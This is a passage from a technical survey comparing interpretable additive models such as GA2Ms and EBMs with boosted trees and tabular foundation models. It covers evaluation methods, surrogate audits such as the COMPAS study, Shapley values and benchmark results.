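Most models have settings that analysts tune by trying several combinations and keeping the best. If they choose by test error, the model with the most combinations has the most chances of a low error by luck. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation. Gerber and Lloyd (2026) give a careful example in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*. They divide the rows into five parts and hold out each part in turn for testing. They split the other four parts again to choose the settings, and only then measure the error on the held-out part.

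Gerber and Lloyd also repeat data preparation on each training set without looking at the test rows, because filling in missing values, encoding categories and selecting inputs all use information from the rows. Some of these steps use the target too.

Gerber and Lloyd compared nine models on 55 regression datasets, but they switched off the EBM's interactions to save computing time. Every result they list under "EBM" is therefore for a GAM. On 13 engineering and simulation datasets, this GAM had an average adjusted R² (roughly the share of variance explained) of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for XGBoost. The study doesn't show how much of that gap, if any, pairwise interactions would have closed. Gerber and Lloyd acknowledge that the setting may understate what the EBM can do, but a reader who sees only the rankings would not know that interactions were switched off.

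They also tried 15 combinations of settings for the EBM and 50 for XGBoost. They gave more trials to models with more settings, which is defensible, so the unequal number of trials seems a smaller problem than the missing pairs. Any comparison should state the number of pairs and the software version, because the default number of pairs has changed several times.

### Why the absence of a gap proves little

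Even when a GA2M matches a black box, the data may contain interactions among three or more features that don't improve the black box's predictions. The error from estimating such interactions can outweigh the error from leaving them out, as Lou and colleagues suggested for their own results.

Repeating the comparison on a quarter, a half and all of the training rows can help show whether the black box is learning something that the GA2M can't express. It probably is if its performance improves relative to the GA2M's as the number of rows grows. This check fails for patterns that neither model can learn, such as parity in a table with many other inputs.

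An average can also hide an interaction that affects few cases. Suppose a model of house prices has an RMSE of 10,000 dollars, and a three-way interaction adds an independent error of 10,000 dollars for 1 per cent of the houses. The mean squared error rises by 1 per cent, so the overall RMSE rises only to 10,050 dollars. For the affected houses, the RMSE is 14,100 dollars, or 41 per cent higher. Comparing the models' errors within important groups, as well as overall, is therefore worthwhile.

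### Putting an interval on the difference

A gap may also be due to chance, so a comparison should give a confidence interval for it. The appropriate interval depends on whether the question is about the error of one fitted model or the average error of a method when trained on datasets of a given size. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*.

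A hospital choosing between two finished models can compare them on a separate test set of N rows by calculating the difference between their losses on each row, using a loss such as the squared error. The 95 per cent interval is the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the row differences. This method does not work for the AUC, which is not an average over individual rows.

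A researcher who wants to know whether GA2Ms in general suit a kind of data needs to account for the choice of training rows too. The usual approach is to split the data at random several times, fit both models on each split and record the difference in error. It is important to use the same splits for both models, because

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are the two models' errors. A split with many unusual test rows tends to raise both errors, which makes the covariance positive and the difference less variable.

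The standard error of an ordinary average would be too small here, because the training sets overlap and the differences are not independent. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for all kinds of data, so every method is a compromise. One of the 13 they compare comes from Nadeau and Bengio, whose well-known correction adds a term for the overlap:

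mean difference ± t × s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

J is the number of splits, s is the standard deviation of the J differences, and t is the usual multiplier for small samples. Suppose the black box's error rate averages 1.0 percentage point lower over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each split uses 80 per cent of the rows for training.

| Method | Calculation | 95% interval for the gap |
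|---|---|---|
| Treating the splits as independent | 1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.8 × √0.10 | 0.43 to 1.57 |
| With the correction | 1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.8 × √(0.10 + 0.25) | −0.07 to 2.07 |

The uncorrected interval suggests a real gap, but the corrected one includes zero. With 100 splits and the same mean and standard deviation, the corrected interval would run from 0.19 to 1.81. Adding more splits would barely narrow it, because the 0.25 in the correction stays the same. To narrow it much further, the researcher needs more rows of data.

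The 2013 paper gives a standard deviation for each model but not for the differences. This is enough to judge the gap of 2.46 on Letter, because the difference would have a standard deviation of only 0.38 even if the two models' errors were uncorrelated. On Physics, the GA2M leads by 0.28, and the standard deviation of the difference could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.44, depending on how the errors are correlated. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the GA2M's lead over the forest on Physics is more than chance.

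### Ten datasets in one paper

An interval from repeated splits covers only one dataset and one team's way of working. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 real datasets. Neither kind was consistently more accurate. The reviewers calculated the ratio of the GAM's error to the network's for each dataset, took its logarithm, and measured how much of the variation lay between papers:

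share = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance within papers)

Differences between papers accounted for most of the variation that remained after adjusting for the year, the field, the size of the dataset, the number of inputs and the size of the network. The share was 76 per cent when the measure was RMSE, 78 per cent for R² and 97 per cent for AUC.

This greatly reduces what a long list of datasets is worth. If results within a paper have a correlation of 0.76, ten datasets from one paper contain about as much information on the typical gap as 1.3 datasets from separate papers:

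10 / (1 + 9 × 0.76) = 1.3

Some of this may be due to the datasets rather than the researchers. Datasets in the same paper often come from the same narrow field, so the true gap may be similar on all of them. The RMSE figure is also unstable. It falls to 27 per cent if the analysis includes only datasets with a known size and number of inputs, and rises to 99 per cent if a statistical method fills in the missing values.

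Still, differences in how people fit the models are a likely cause. Doohan and colleagues could not test this, because most papers gave too little detail about tuning and data preparation. Only 35 per cent of the datasets came with enough detail to work out the network's size. Among those, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting its input layer, so many GAMs were compared with a very small neural network. The review also has little on pairwise interactions, because it covers GAMs rather than GA2Ms.

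### Fitting the ladder to a black box's predictions

An analyst can also fit a GA2M to the predictions of a black box instead of the recorded outcomes. The GA2M is then a surrogate, a readable model that imitates another one. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) lists GA2Ms among the promising choices for surrogates. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the black box, which is different from its accuracy in predicting real outcomes.

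Training a GA2M to imitate a black box's predictions removes the noise in the outcomes from the comparison. Suppose that noise makes up 70 per cent of a target's variance and that the black box has learned the rest perfectly. A GA2M that captures nine-tenths of what the black box has learned explains 27 per cent of the variance in the outcomes, compared with the black box's 30. Random variation can easily hide a gap of three points. Measured against the black box's predictions, the same GA2M explains 90 per cent of the variance, which leaves a gap of ten points. That gap comes from the black box's interactions among three or more features, plus any error in fitting the GA2M.

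In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues tested whether surrogate curves show what a network has learned. They trained a network on pneumonia data in which doctors had replaced measurements such as respiration rate with a few broad ranges. Then they fitted an additive surrogate to the network's output, using the original measurements as inputs. The surrogate's curves had steps at the edges of the doctors' ranges, although they had not given it those ranges.

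Most of the surrogates had no pairwise terms. On bicycle hire data, one such surrogate had an RMSE of 0.92 against the network's output and 0.98 against the true values. Most of its error therefore seems to come from structure in the network that single-feature curves can't express, presumably because rush hours matter only on working days. A surrogate's plots can be read as a description of the black box only if the surrogate closely matches the black box's output.

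### Auditing the COMPAS score

A surrogate can be useful even if the black box is secret. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) audited four risk scores using only records of the scores, the outcomes and some of the inputs. They fitted one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same rows and software. Where the two curves for an input differ, that input affects the score in a way the outcomes would not justify.

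Two of the scores tested the method. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other signs. The surrogate recovered these numbers exactly and assigned zero to every other input. The other was the Chicago police's score for involvement in shootings, which the police had said uses 8 of the 16 inputs in their data. The surrogate's curves for the other 8 inputs, which include race and sex, were flat.

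For COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for previous offences but different effects for race. The model of the scores gave black defendants a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the model of the outcomes did. It also rated women as riskier than the outcomes justified. Chang and colleagues later found that the race curve for these data depends on the fitting algorithm. Using the same algorithm for both models reduces that problem but probably doesn't remove it. ProPublica's records of reoffending are also flawed, so judging the score against them is uncertain.

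To tell real differences between curves from noise, Tan and colleagues refitted both models on many splits and used the variance formula above, including the covariance, to put an interval around each difference. They also built the ladder for each score. The table gives the RMSE of each imitation, on the scale of the score:

| Score | Scale | Linear | GAM | GA2M | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
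| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

The absence of a gap can be misleading. The forest predicts COMPAS scores no better than the GA2M does, but this does not show that COMPAS is a simple additive formula. All four models miss by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, so none of them has reproduced it. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, probably because COMPAS uses inputs that ProPublica's data lack.

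Tan and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether the two models make their errors on the same people. If a missing input affects both the score and the outcome, both models should do badly on people for whom it matters. The correlation between the errors was weak but in the expected direction for COMPAS, at 0.10 to 0.13, and close to zero for the other three scores.

When the models predicted real outcomes in Chicago, the GA2M had a slightly higher AUC than the forest (0.95 against 0.93). Imitating the Chicago score instead removed the noise in those outcomes. The forest was then clearly better, and adding pairs to the GAM closed only 22 per cent of its gap to the forest. The score therefore probably contains structure beyond pairs that helps little in predicting shootings. Part of that structure may depend on the scale, because Tan and colleagues transformed the score before fitting.

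### Imitating a wind farm's controller

A surrogate can also replace the black box. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network for controlling an offshore wind farm. It had learned by trial and error when the farm should produce more or less power than it had sold in advance. Such deviations earn or cost money, depending on whether they help to balance the grid. Operators rarely use such controllers because nobody can explain their decisions, so the researchers trained an EBM to imitate the network.

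The table gives the share of the variance in the network's decisions that each imitation reproduced, and the reduction in the wind farm's imbalance costs compared with no control:

| Controller | Variance reproduced | Reduction in costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple price rule | – | 54% |
| Decision tree, three levels | 45% | 77% |
| EBM chosen with experts | 57% | 82% |
| EBM with all pairs | 61% | 89% |
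| LightGBM | 72% | – |
| Original network | 100% | 93% |

Fidelity was a poor guide to usefulness. The EBM with all pairs failed to capture 39 per cent of the variance in the network's decisions but achieved nearly the same savings, so many of its errors can't have mattered much. LightGBM, itself a black box, captured only 72 per cent of the variance, so interactions beyond pairs account for only part of what the EBM missed. Some of the rest may be randomness, because networks of this type choose actions probabilistically.

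The network has five inputs, so the full EBM has five curves and ten heat maps. Experts objected to one curve because it made the wind farm keep deviating in the same direction, even if the deviation came from a bad wind forecast and did not help the grid. Bruninx and colleagues replaced that curve with a heat map that accounts for the forecast error, and kept only one curve and six heat maps in total. They also gave more weight to decisions that involved more money. Making every term justifiable reduced the controller's savings from 89 to 82 per cent. All of these savings come from simulations with real data from the second half of 2023, and no wind farm has used the controller yet.

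### Shapley values and additive models

Many people explain black boxes with Shapley values instead of surrogates. A Shapley value is one input's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. To calculate it, a program reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes when it reveals the input in question, and averages that change over all possible orders. SHAP, the method in the studies of data scientists by Kaur and Naqvi, uses these values.

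Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that if the black box is a GAM, the Shapley value of each input equals the height of its centred curve. This holds even for correlated inputs, provided that the program fills in unrevealed inputs independently of the revealed ones. When they plotted the Shapley values of a fitted GAM against one of its inputs, the points lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve.

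For a GA2M, each heat map's score is split equally between its two inputs:

Shapley value of xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In a more complex model, each input's Shapley value also includes a third of every three-way term that involves it, a quarter of every four-way term, and so on. In the AND model from the discussion of purification, with equally common inputs, each curve is −0.25 for "no" and 0.25 for "yes", and the heat map is 0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ. The Shapley value of an input is its curve value plus half the heat map value. If both inputs are "yes", the first input's value is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If only the first is "yes", its value is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

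A plot of Shapley values against the first input would therefore show two heights for "yes". This is why such plots usually look like a cloud scattered around a curve. Readers can't tell from a single Shapley value how much of it comes from an interaction, and an input can have a value of zero because several interactions cancel out. Shapley values for pairs solve this problem for a GA2M because they reproduce its curves and heat maps exactly.

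Bordt and von Luxburg also used the method in reverse to measure how many inputs typically interact in a black box. They split each model's function into terms that involve one input, two inputs and so on, then averaged the number of inputs per term, weighting each term by the size of its contribution. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training rows, had a very high average but tended to be less accurate than a GAM. So a black box can contain many complicated interactions that don't help it predict, and a surrogate that leaves them out may lose nothing useful.

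## How close do they come to black-box models in accuracy?

The hospital models from 2015 are early evidence that a GA2M can match a black box. Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model by AUC on both of their tasks:

| Model | Readmission within 30 days | Pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.7835 | 0.8493 |
| GA2M | 0.7833 | 0.8576 |
| GAM | 0.7795 | 0.8542 |
| Random forest | 0.7671 | 0.8460 |
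| Logistic regression | 0.7523 | 0.8432 |

On readmission, the GA2M and the boosted trees have nearly the same AUC. On pneumonia, the GA2M's AUC is 0.008 higher, but the test set of 4,352 patients contains only about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.011. The difference between two models tested on the same patients is less uncertain than the individual AUCs, but the paper gives no interval for it. The neural networks that researchers had rejected in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the GA2M roughly matched them too.

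Both results come from one team that helped to develop the method. Larger comparisons by other researchers are therefore more informative.

### Twenty datasets, then forty

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and used cross-validation throughout, which took 68,500 model runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A readable model therefore does not have to be less accurate, although black boxes could still be somewhat more accurate on average.

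Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six models on 40 yes/no classification tasks, using nested cross-validation. Only 24 of the datasets are real. The other 16 are synthetic, and many of them contain a specific pattern of interactions. The table shows the EBM and the two black boxes:

| Model | Mean rank among six models, all 40 datasets | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean AUC, 16 synthetic datasets |
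|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 2.75 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 |

On the real datasets, the three models are within 0.002 of one another. The EBM's lead over LightGBM on the synthetic datasets comes almost entirely from one that contains two pairwise interactions among 100 inputs. The EBM scored 0.956 on it and LightGBM scored 0.870. LightGBM has a slightly higher average than the EBM over the other 39 datasets.

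The same dataset is evidence against one of Krishnamoorthy's criticisms of the EBM, that ranking pairs by residuals can miss an interaction between inputs that have little effect on their own. If the single-input curves explain nothing, the whole interaction remains in the residuals, where FAST can detect it. The EBM's score suggests that FAST detected both pairs.

### Where the EBM falls behind

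The near-tie on real data hides large differences in both directions. To three decimals, the EBM has the higher AUC on 10 of the 24 datasets, LightGBM on 11, and they tie on 3. These are LightGBM's five largest leads, followed by the EBM's four largest:

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 11 | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 5,404 | 5 | 0.926 | 0.961 |
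| Magic (telescope readings) | 19,020 | 10 | 0.918 | 0.938 |
| California houses | 20,640 | 8 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 15 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 0.895 | 0.879 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.829 | 0.810 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 19 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Dataset size seems to matter most. On average, the EBM's AUC is 0.014 higher than LightGBM's on the eight datasets with up to 1,000 rows and 0.009 lower on the 16 larger ones. This would make sense if leaving out higher-order interactions mainly helps when there is too little data to estimate them. The EBM's advantage on small datasets is uncertain, however, because over half of it comes from the hepatitis dataset. Only about 32 of the 155 patients in that dataset belong to the rarer class, or roughly six in each test set.

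The EBM does worst on tables with thousands of rows and a few numerical measurements. Magic was also the dataset where pairs closed the smallest share of the gap in 2013. Phoneme has only ten pairs of inputs, so an EBM with InterpretML's current defaults would include them all. If Krishnamoorthy's EBM did too, the gap on Phoneme must come from interactions among three or more inputs or from the way the EBM fits its terms.

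A small difference in AUC can mean a large difference in ordering mistakes. On the phoneme dataset, the EBM has an AUC of 0.926 and LightGBM has 0.961, so the EBM puts 7.4 per cent of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, almost twice LightGBM's 3.9 per cent.

The two models are almost equally accurate on several datasets about people. Their AUCs differ by at most 0.001 on data about reoffending, credit card default, home equity loans and customers leaving a telephone company.

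Black-box models can also fail to learn patterns that a GA2M cannot represent. In one synthetic dataset, the target depends on the parity of groups of three inputs, which no GA2M can express. LightGBM and XGBoost can express it, but with 10,000 rows and 12 inputs they scored 0.507 and 0.503, no better than guessing.

### Ratings on TabArena

TabArena is a public leaderboard for models of tabular data that its maintainers update as new models appear. For its launch, Erickson and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and tasks for which a random split into training and test rows would be unrealistic. The remaining datasets have 500 to 250,000 training rows.

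Erickson and colleagues ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random configurations. A "tuned" entry uses the configuration that did best in cross-validation on the training data. A "tuned and ensembled" entry is a weighted average of the predictions from several configurations. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for their model.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. On each dataset, every model plays every other, and the one with the lower error wins. If a model's rating is d points below its opponent's, its expected share of wins is

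1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A model rated 400 points lower should therefore win on about 9 per cent of datasets. The scale sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ratings from the end of October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries:

| Model | 2025: default | 2025: tuned | 2025: ensembled | October 2026: default | October 2026: tuned | October 2026: ensembled |
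|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1198 | 1231 | 1286 | 1192 | 1220 | 1254 |
| LightGBM | 1197 | 1446 | 1527 | 1184 | 1368 | 1411 |
| CatBoost | 1427 | 1469 | 1482 | 1361 | 1389 | 1400 |
| XGBoost | 1225 | 1404 | 1440 | 1209 | 1336 | 1359 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1149 | 1197 | 1000 | 1138 | 1173 |

In both years, the EBM's best entry ranks above the best random forest and below all three boosted-tree programs. The 2025 ratings imply that it should beat LightGBM's best entry on 20 per cent of datasets, and the 2026 ratings imply 29 per cent.

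A rating depends on which other models are in the pool, so this change does not show that the EBM improved. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates LightGBM's best entry at 1483 instead of 1411 in a table of 37 selected methods on the same 51 datasets.

The tuned EBM, at 1220, is the most relevant EBM entry for a transparent baseline. An ensemble of EBMs with different settings may contain many more pairwise interactions than any of its members, and if it averages their probabilities, its terms no longer add up on the log-odds scale.

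### From ratings to errors

Elo ratings count how often a model wins, but not by how much. TabArena also reports improvability, which is the percentage by which the best model on a dataset reduces another model's error:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error

The error is 1 − AUC for yes/no targets, log-loss for targets with more than two classes and RMSE for regression. In October 2026, the average improvability over all datasets was 20.6 per cent for the ensembled EBM and 17.1 per cent for ensembled LightGBM. Relative to the best model, the EBM's error is therefore about 1/(1 − 0.206) and LightGBM's about 1/(1 − 0.171), which gives a ratio of

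(1 − 0.171) / (1 − 0.206) = 1.04

The EBM's typical error is about 4 per cent higher, though this conversion is approximate because it uses averages over very different datasets. The comparisons below use the same calculation and each model's best entry. Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model, had the highest rating at the time.

| Opponent | Datasets the EBM should win | EBM's error compared with the opponent's: all | Classification | Regression |
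|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 82% | 17% lower | 13% lower | 27% lower |
| Random forest | 61% | 3% lower | 4% lower | 1% higher |
| LightGBM | 29% | 4% higher | 4% higher | 7% higher |
| Kumo-Tabular | 2% | 20% higher | 21% higher | 19% higher |

A deficit of 4 per cent to LightGBM may be acceptable in exchange for a readable model. The rating gap of 156 points sounds large because LightGBM wins often, but it usually wins by a small margin.

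The EBM does worse in regression, where its rating of 1150 is slightly below the random forest's 1183. With only 13 datasets, that order could easily be chance, since the EBM's 95 per cent interval extends 190 points below its rating. The larger gap to LightGBM, rated 1515, is less likely to be chance. Having too few pairs could explain part of it, because InterpretML's default number for regression is far below its recommended number for accuracy.

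### Why the studies disagree

The EBM matches LightGBM in Krishnamoorthy's results but is clearly behind it on TabArena. One reason is the choice of datasets. Krishnamoorthy included only yes/no tasks, converting house prices and wine ratings into yes/no targets, so the comparison leaves out regression, where the EBM is weakest on TabArena. TabArena leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows, such as the heart disease and hepatitis data on which the EBM did so well.

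Tuning and ensembling have an even larger effect. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM had almost the same rating in 2025. Tuning and ensembling raised LightGBM's rating by 330 points and the EBM's by 88. Krishnamoorthy tuned both models but did not combine configurations, and the search for LightGBM's settings took about eight seconds per training set. With light tuning, the two models will therefore tend to score closer together.

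The comparison also depends on how results are combined across datasets. In an average of AUCs, the EBM's large win on 155 hepatitis patients offsets several smaller losses on datasets with thousands of rows. In an Elo rating, each dataset counts equally regardless of the margin, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.05.

Most of the disagreement disappears if we look only at TabArena's classification tasks with default settings, where the EBM is rated 1245, ahead of XGBoost at 1225 and LightGBM at 1185. In regression with default settings, LightGBM leads the EBM by 1233 to 1043. CatBoost is ahead of the EBM on both kinds of task, even without tuning. The EBM is therefore as accurate as boosted trees for some combinations of task, program and settings, but not in general.

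### Foundation models are now the strongest rivals

For years, a model that matched boosted trees in accuracy matched the best models available for tabular data, but tabular foundation models such as TabPFN overtook boosted trees in 2025 and 2026. Most of these newer models learn from synthetic tables. To make one, a program typically generates a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable is a noisy function of its causes, and then uses some of the variables as inputs and one as the target.

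For a new table, the model reads the labelled rows and predicts the remaining ones directly. As *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the French company Neuralk-AI, explains, networks of this kind approximate the average

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the set of labelled rows, and φ is a process that could have generated the table. Each process makes a prediction for a new row x, and processes that fit the labelled rows better get more weight. The predictions are good if the real table resembles the synthetic ones.

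In 2025, tabular foundation models already led on small tables, but TabPFNv2 could handle only 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs. By the end of October 2026, foundation models held the top 19 places on TabArena, and the best boosted-tree entry, LightGBM, was 25th. A GA2M that matched LightGBM would still have an error about 15 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

LightGBM can represent interactions of any order and still shares most of the EBM's 20 per cent deficit to Kumo-Tabular, so most of that deficit does not come from the EBM's restriction to pairs. The foundation model seems to make better use of the same rows, probably because its training has taught it which patterns are plausible. Fitting a GA2M to a foundation model's predictions would show how much of this advantage can be expressed in curves and heat maps.

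Some of the black-box models' advantage may come from interactions among more than two inputs. On artificial tests that Neuralk-AI designed, its models Seldon and Seldon-Mini learned the parity of eight yes/no inputs, which depends on all eight at once. It is unclear how often real tables contain similar patterns.

The lead may also be smaller on other data than it is on TabArena. Erickson and colleagues warn that developers could tune a foundation model to the benchmark's public datasets or even train it on them. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, provides a partial check. Some of its tasks involve predicting later rows from earlier ones or making predictions for new groups. Kumo-Tabular also ranks first there in Cheng and colleagues' report, but its lead in regression is smaller. LightGBM's error is about 5 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's, compared with 11 per cent on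 TabArena. None of the 41 methods on BeyondArena is an EBM, so the benchmark can't show how well a GA2M performs on such tasks.

Boosted trees also remain strong on some kinds of table. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a blog post, reports that foundation models won about 83 per cent of the time on 189 classification tasks from TabBench V2, a benchmark that Neuralk-AI runs. Boosted trees tended to win on yes/no tasks with more than 44,000 rows and on smaller tables with many categorical inputs. On tables like these, comparing a GA2M with boosted trees alone may still be enough, but on others the comparison should include a foundation model.

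### Training and prediction costs

Erickson and colleagues measured the median time each model needs per 1,000 rows. The training time for tuned entries includes the whole search for settings.

| Entry | Training (seconds) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, default | 4.7 | 0.04 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,332 | 0.02 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,332 | 0.20 |
| LightGBM, default | 2.0 | 0.14 |
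| LightGBM, tuned | 417 | 0.33 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 417 | 2.64 |
| Random forest, default | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| TabPFNv2, default | 3.4 | 0.31 |

The EBM takes two to three times as long to train as LightGBM. Krishnamoorthy found a similar ratio for tuning (21 seconds against 8) and a larger one for a single fit (2.3 seconds against 0.4). But the EBM predicts quickly because it only looks up numbers and adds them. The tuned EBM has the shortest prediction time of all 44 entries in the 2025 paper.

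Foundation models need no training on the new table, but they must process its labelled rows to make predictions. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the ten best entries on TabArena in November 2026 had median prediction times from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds per 1,000 rows. Each team used its own hardware, so these times are only roughly comparable with the EBM's. Predicting a million rows takes 20 seconds at 0.02 seconds per 1,000 rows, and more than two hours at 8 seconds per 1,000.

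## Do more elaborate interpretable models do better?

Researchers keep proposing interpretable models that build a GA2M's terms differently or replace them. Such a model is worth its extra complexity if it predicts better than a GA2M, or if it is about as accurate and easier to read.

### Neural networks instead of trees

*GAMI-Net* (2020) introduced a GA2M of the same name that uses a small neural network for each curve and each heat map. The program fits the curves and removes those that barely help on validation data. FAST then ranks the pairs in which at least one input still has a curve. The program removes the least useful pairs too, then retrains all the remaining networks together, whereas an EBM leaves its curves frozen.

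The result is smoother plots, and often fewer of them. On data about a bank's marketing campaign, GAMI-Net kept 11 of 16 curves and 8 of 20 heat maps and had an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.932 for an EBM with all 36 terms. The two models were also about equally accurate on 20 regression datasets.

GAMI-Net's largest win came on a smooth synthetic function of six inputs, with 94 irrelevant inputs added. With 10,000 rows, its RMSE was 1.04, close to the minimum of 1 set by the noise, while the EBM's was 1.80 and XGBoost's was 1.63. GAMI-Net's smooth curves and pruning suit this function unusually well.

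*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) introduced NODE-GA2M, which uses layers of soft trees. These replace each yes-or-no cut with a gradual one, so they can be trained like a neural network. Each tree starts with weighted mixtures of all the inputs, and training concentrates the weights until the tree uses at most two, so the model needs no separate step to rank pairs. Trees in different layers connect only if they use the same pair.

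On eight datasets with about 5,000 to 285,000 rows, NODE-GA2M and an EBM with pairs were about equally accurate. On five datasets with at least 500,000 rows, NODE-GA2M's error was on average 3.6 per cent lower. The EBM could not run on a sixth dataset of that size, which has 2,000 inputs.

However, Chang and colleagues searched for good NODE-GA2M settings on each large dataset but fixed the EBM at 64 pairs. One of those datasets has 90 inputs and so 4,005 possible pairs, of which InterpretML's current default would include 450. With default settings, NODE-GA2M's average advantage falls to 1.7 per cent, so about half of the original advantage came from tuning, and it does worse than the EBM on one of the five datasets.

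NODE-GA2M is also harder to read than one would expect of a method that selects interactions automatically. Chang and colleagues count 154 interactions in a model of deaths in intensive care, but its 17 inputs can form only 136 pairs. The model probably contains every possible pair, because 136 pairs, 17 single-input curves and a constant add up to 154.

One advantage of the neural approach is that it can learn from rows with unknown outcomes, by training to predict hidden inputs. Chang and colleagues tested this on a version without pairwise interactions, using at most 10 per cent of the labels. It beat the EBM on three of six datasets.

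### A comparison on the same data

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, which introduced the CALM, also compares the neural GA2Ms with EBMs on 24 real datasets. The table gives the RMSE on five of them:

| Dataset | GAM | CALM | GAMI-Net | NODE-GA2M | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 100.2 | 62.4 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
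| California houses | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Aerofoil noise | 4.54 | 3.05 | 4.79 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.76 | 3.49 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Household energy use | 83.8 | 82.9 | 180.1 | 82.2 | 76.1 | 68.0 |

Twelve of the 14 regression datasets have results precise enough to compare. The EBM had a lower average error than GAMI-Net on 11 of them and than NODE-GA2M on 10, though the differences were often small. It used 14 heat maps on average, compared with 89 for NODE-GA2M. Nobody tuned the models, which may have hurt the neural ones more, since they tend to depend heavily on their settings. NODE-GA2M also had a limit of five minutes per fit. On aerofoil noise, GAMI-Net did worse than a GAM, and on household energy its error varied enormously between test folds.

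### Conditional curves on 24 datasets

The CALM gives an input several curves and uses the other inputs to decide which one applies. Its developers count a win only if two average scores differ by more than the larger of their standard deviations across five folds. By this rule, the CALM beat an EBM without pairs on 11 of the 24 datasets and never lost to it. It won once against an EBM with pairs, drew 12 times and lost 11 times, with eight of the losses on regression datasets.

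On bicycle hire, the CALM closes 62 per cent of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost, and the EBM with pairs closes 75 per cent. On aerofoil noise, the figures are 50 and 83 per cent. The CALM beat the EBM only on the Parkinson's data, where the EBM included 18 of the 171 possible pairs. Today's default would allow 95, so the CALM might not win if the comparison were rerun.

The CALM loses accuracy but gives the reader less to look at. It adds about eight curves to a GAM, whereas the EBM adds 14 or 15 heat maps. The CALM also keeps a single plot for each input, so a prediction splits into one number per input.

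Users can recover some accuracy by using deeper trees. In regression, the median share of the gap closed rises from 17 per cent with one level of splits to 37 per cent with two and 49 per cent with three. But each extra level roughly doubles the number of interactions in the model, and at three levels a single plot can contain eight curves.

### One simple hill for each pair

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that being able to draw a heat map is not enough, because many are too irregular to check against what experts know. A Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) restricts every pairwise term to a single hill or valley:

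f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = a × exp( −½(u² + v²) )

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley. The values u and v measure how far a case lies from the centre along the two axes of an ellipse, in units of the hill's width. The width can differ on each side of the centre, so one slope can be steep and the other gentle. Eight numbers describe each term: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. An EBM heat map with 64 bins per side has 4,096 values.

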